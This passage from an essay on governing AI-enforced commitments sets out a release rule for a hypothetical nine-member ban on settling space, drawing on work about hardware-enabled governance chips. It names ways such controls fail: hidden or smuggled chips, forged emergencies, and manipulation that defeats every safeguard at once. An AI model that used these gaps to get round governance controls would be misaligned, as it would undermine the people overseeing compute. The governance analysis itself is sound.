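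For the victim, this is about the worst wrongful retention possible, and it could happen with any AI-enforced deal between rivals. A release rule that needs both sides' signatures should therefore have an exception for breach. If a trustee accepted by both sides finds that one has cheated, the other should be able to leave without the cheater's consent. The trustee will then be the obvious target for anyone who wants to fake a breach.

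Verification also has a weakness. When a deal collapses, both sides still have all their unrestricted computing power and can turn it to the forbidden work at once. Enforcement would also be safer than verification if a side could win decisively by breaking the rules for a few hours, but Aarne and Petrie didn't think such a quick win was plausible when they wrote.

### What stands in the way

Nobody has built these chips. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) still classed the design as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It gave a lower rating, "speculative", to schemes in which a training run starts only after several governments have signed. One open question for those schemes is what to do when a signatory doesn't respond,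 and the nine have to settle the same question for their trustee.

Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier research 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips would run for years with few or no guarantees. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes instead spreading thousands of tiny locks across each chip so that an attacker can't disable them all, but this design faces the same delay.

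The controls companies use today are much more modest. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has begun requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run software that verifies where their chips are. Knowing a chip's location would help to enforce an agreement, but it falls far short of restricting the chip to uses the agreement allows.

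Rivals would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each build one and require the outputs to match, so that a secret back door in either would achieve nothing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) would avoid the problem by tapping every cable that leaves a data centre and recording fingerprints of the data. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. A small team could probably build a demonstration in a few months, but the taps can only help to catch violations, not prevent them.

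States can leave even a perfectly enforced agreement by making ordinary chips again. Petrie and colleagues accept this but note that the exit would be gradual enough for others to react. No country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties might deliberately keep it that way.

Hidden chips are a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into controlling the chips inside the system, tracking newly made ones and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first of these tasks to become impossible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its search for large data centres located only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably detect facilities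 that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls.

The last worry is abuse by governments. Aarne and Petrie concede that the potential for it is great in a worldwide regime for controlling computing power. They would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it off personal devices, require several states to approve each rule, and guarantee some basic computing to everyone. These limits are sensible, but most of them protect states from each other. If all the approving states wanted a rule against the same dissidents, only the guarantee of basic computing would protect those dissidents.

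### A full release rule for the nine

Chips like these could make sure that the enforcing AI runs only the version that the nine have signed. Five members could then no longer retrain the AI on their own, because the chips would reject the new version. Restoring the original would still be easy. The chips could not enforce the space ban directly. A guarantee processor can check computations but not what people do with the results, so it can't distinguish an engine design for a cargo ship from one for a colony.

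With the AI locked in this way, the nine could adopt the following release rule:

1. **Filing.** Any three members may file a request, with their reasons and evidence in public. Only one request can be open at a time. If a request fails, nobody may file another for five years unless the trustee finds that important facts have changed. Withdrawing a request carries no penalty.
2. **Waiting.** The ban stays in force for 15 days. The three must then confirm that they still want release, or the request lapses.
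3. **Voting.** All nine vote in person, and release needs six votes.
4. **Review.** The trustee may refuse release on only four grounds: someone forged votes or evidence, someone threatened or paid a member, a fact on which the request depends is false, or the release would break a promise to an outside party. If the trustee doesn't answer, the decision passes to a substitute.
5. **Emergency suspension.** If eight members vote for it and the trustee's own instruments confirm the danger, refuge ships may leave within two days.
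6. **Expiry.** The ban ends after fifty years. Six members can extend it by ten years at a time, but they must vote at least two years before it ends.
7. **Changes.** Changing any of these clauses is at least as hard as getting a release under it, and nobody may abolish the possibility of release.

The list of grounds keeps the trustee from becoming a tenth and most powerful member. A trustee who only thinks settlement is a bad idea has to let it go ahead. This gives up some protection, since the trustee might be right, but the nine members have already voted on that question.

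The 15-day wait comes from the earlier formula, assuming moods last five days on average. If the nine's moods last 60 days on average, they would need a 180-day wait to filter out the same share. They would also need the longer wait if the ban reassures a rival who needs time to respond.

The emergency clause is the most dangerous of the seven because it is the fastest. Eight honest members would almost never agree on a false alarm by chance, but if a forged report of an approaching asteroid convinces each of the nine members with a probability of 0.9, at least eight will vote for suspension 77% of the time. The trustee therefore has to check the danger with separate instruments. The members can also limit the harm from a mistake. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than forty years to reach the nearest star, so they could let it leave now and decide later whether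 its passengers may claim anything on arrival. Enforcing that decision would be hard, but an enforcing AI on board might be able to do it.

Expiry shifts the burden of persuasion to members who want to keep the ban. During the first fifty years, ending the ban takes six votes, but after that it expires unless six members vote to extend it. A minority of four can therefore block release for fifty years but not indefinitely. Members must approve any extension two years before the ban expires, which gives everyone time to prepare for its end and ensures that a missed vote isn't discovered only on the last day.

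### How the errors combine

With a six-vote threshold, 2.5% of mistaken requests pass the vote. The wait lets through 5% of requests that arise from a passing mood. If the two work independently, 2.5% × 5%, or about 0.13%, of mistaken requests get past both. If the trustee finds grounds to refuse half of those, about 0.06% remain, or about one in 1,600.

This figure is far too optimistic, because someone could defeat all the layers with the same trick. A persuasive adviser might win over six members, keep them convinced for longer than the waiting period and give the trustee the same false evidence. If there is a 2% chance that a mistaken request comes with such lasting manipulation, the chance of wrongful release rises to about 2.1%, with manipulation accounting for about 97% of that.

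Each layer also stops some justified requests. Suppose the three who filed miss the confirmation deadline 5% of the time, and the trustee refuses 5% of the justified requests it receives.

| Rule | Wrongful release if errors are independent | Wrongful release with a 2% chance of manipulation | Wrongful retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 votes | 2.5% | 4.5% | 27% |
| 6 votes and the wait | 0.13% | 2.1% | 31% |
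| 6 votes, the wait and the trustee | 0.06% | 2.1% | 34% |

On these numbers, the wait is well worth having. The trustee blocks an extra 3% of justified requests and prevents almost no wrongful releases. But if the trustee has independent sources and can catch half of the manipulations, wrongful release falls to 1.1%.

Raising the threshold above six votes would be a poor way to improve this design. Requiring seven would reduce wrongful release only from 2.06% to 2.01%, while increasing wrongful retention from 34% to 58%. Requiring five would raise wrongful release to 2.2% and cut wrongful retention to 19%. If one request in ten is justified, six votes are better than five only when a wrongful release is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful retention. It may well be that much worse for a commitment about settling the stars. For many other commitments, a simple majority would be enough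 once a wait and a trustee are in place.

The results are more sensitive to how long mistaken wishes last. If the temptation to settle lasts a year on average, 96% of mistaken requests outlast a 15-day wait, and wrongful release rises from 2.1% to 3.2%.

These are also rates for a single request. If members file ten mistaken requests over fifty years, and manipulators get a fresh chance each time, there is a 19% chance that at least one will succeed. If they file one every year, the chance is 65%. This is why the design has the five-year bar after a failed request, although the bar will sometimes delay a good request that failed the first time.

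People who want to end the ban can still bypass the release rule. Locked chips and launch permits would make it much harder to retrain the AI or cut its power, but they would do little about a rival AI on hidden chips. In the earlier example, that risk was 10% over fifty years, about the same as the risk from five mistaken requests under this design.

### Gaps and partial remedies

| Mechanism | What it stops | What it leaves open | What helps to cover the gap |
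|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Requests made in a passing mood | False beliefs that last, and emergencies | A trustee with separate sources; emergency suspension |
| Supermajority | Release by a narrow majority, and scattered errors of judgement | Errors that most members share, and holdouts | The trustee; an expiry date |
| Split keys | Impostors, a single thief and the loss of a few keys | Flaws shared by many devices, and signers under threat | Different kinds of device; a wait during which a few holders can cancel |
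| Trustee | Forgery, bribery, and harm to people without a vote | Capture by the principals, and too much caution | Several appointing bodies; listed grounds for refusal; an expiry date |
| Protected release rule | Two-step attacks, and votes to make the commitment permanent | Mistakes in the protected text, and bypasses | A small unamendable core; chips that run only signed versions |
| Emergency suspension | Harm from waiting during a disaster | Forged emergencies | The trustee's own instruments; limits on what the suspension allows |
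| Expiry date | Permanent deadlock and lost keys | Rivals who prepare for the last day, and extensions made out of habit | An early deadline for extensions; a supermajority to extend |
| Fallback rules | A complete lock when nobody can sign | Loopholes that nobody can close | Very narrow permissions; an expiry date |
| Ratchet | Later tightening by a faction | Mistaken loosening that nobody can reverse | A wait and a trustee's review before each loosening |
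| Jointly controlled chips | Retraining the AI without approval | Hidden or newly made chips, and a flaw that frees only one side | Inspections and chip tracking; a right to leave after a proven breach |
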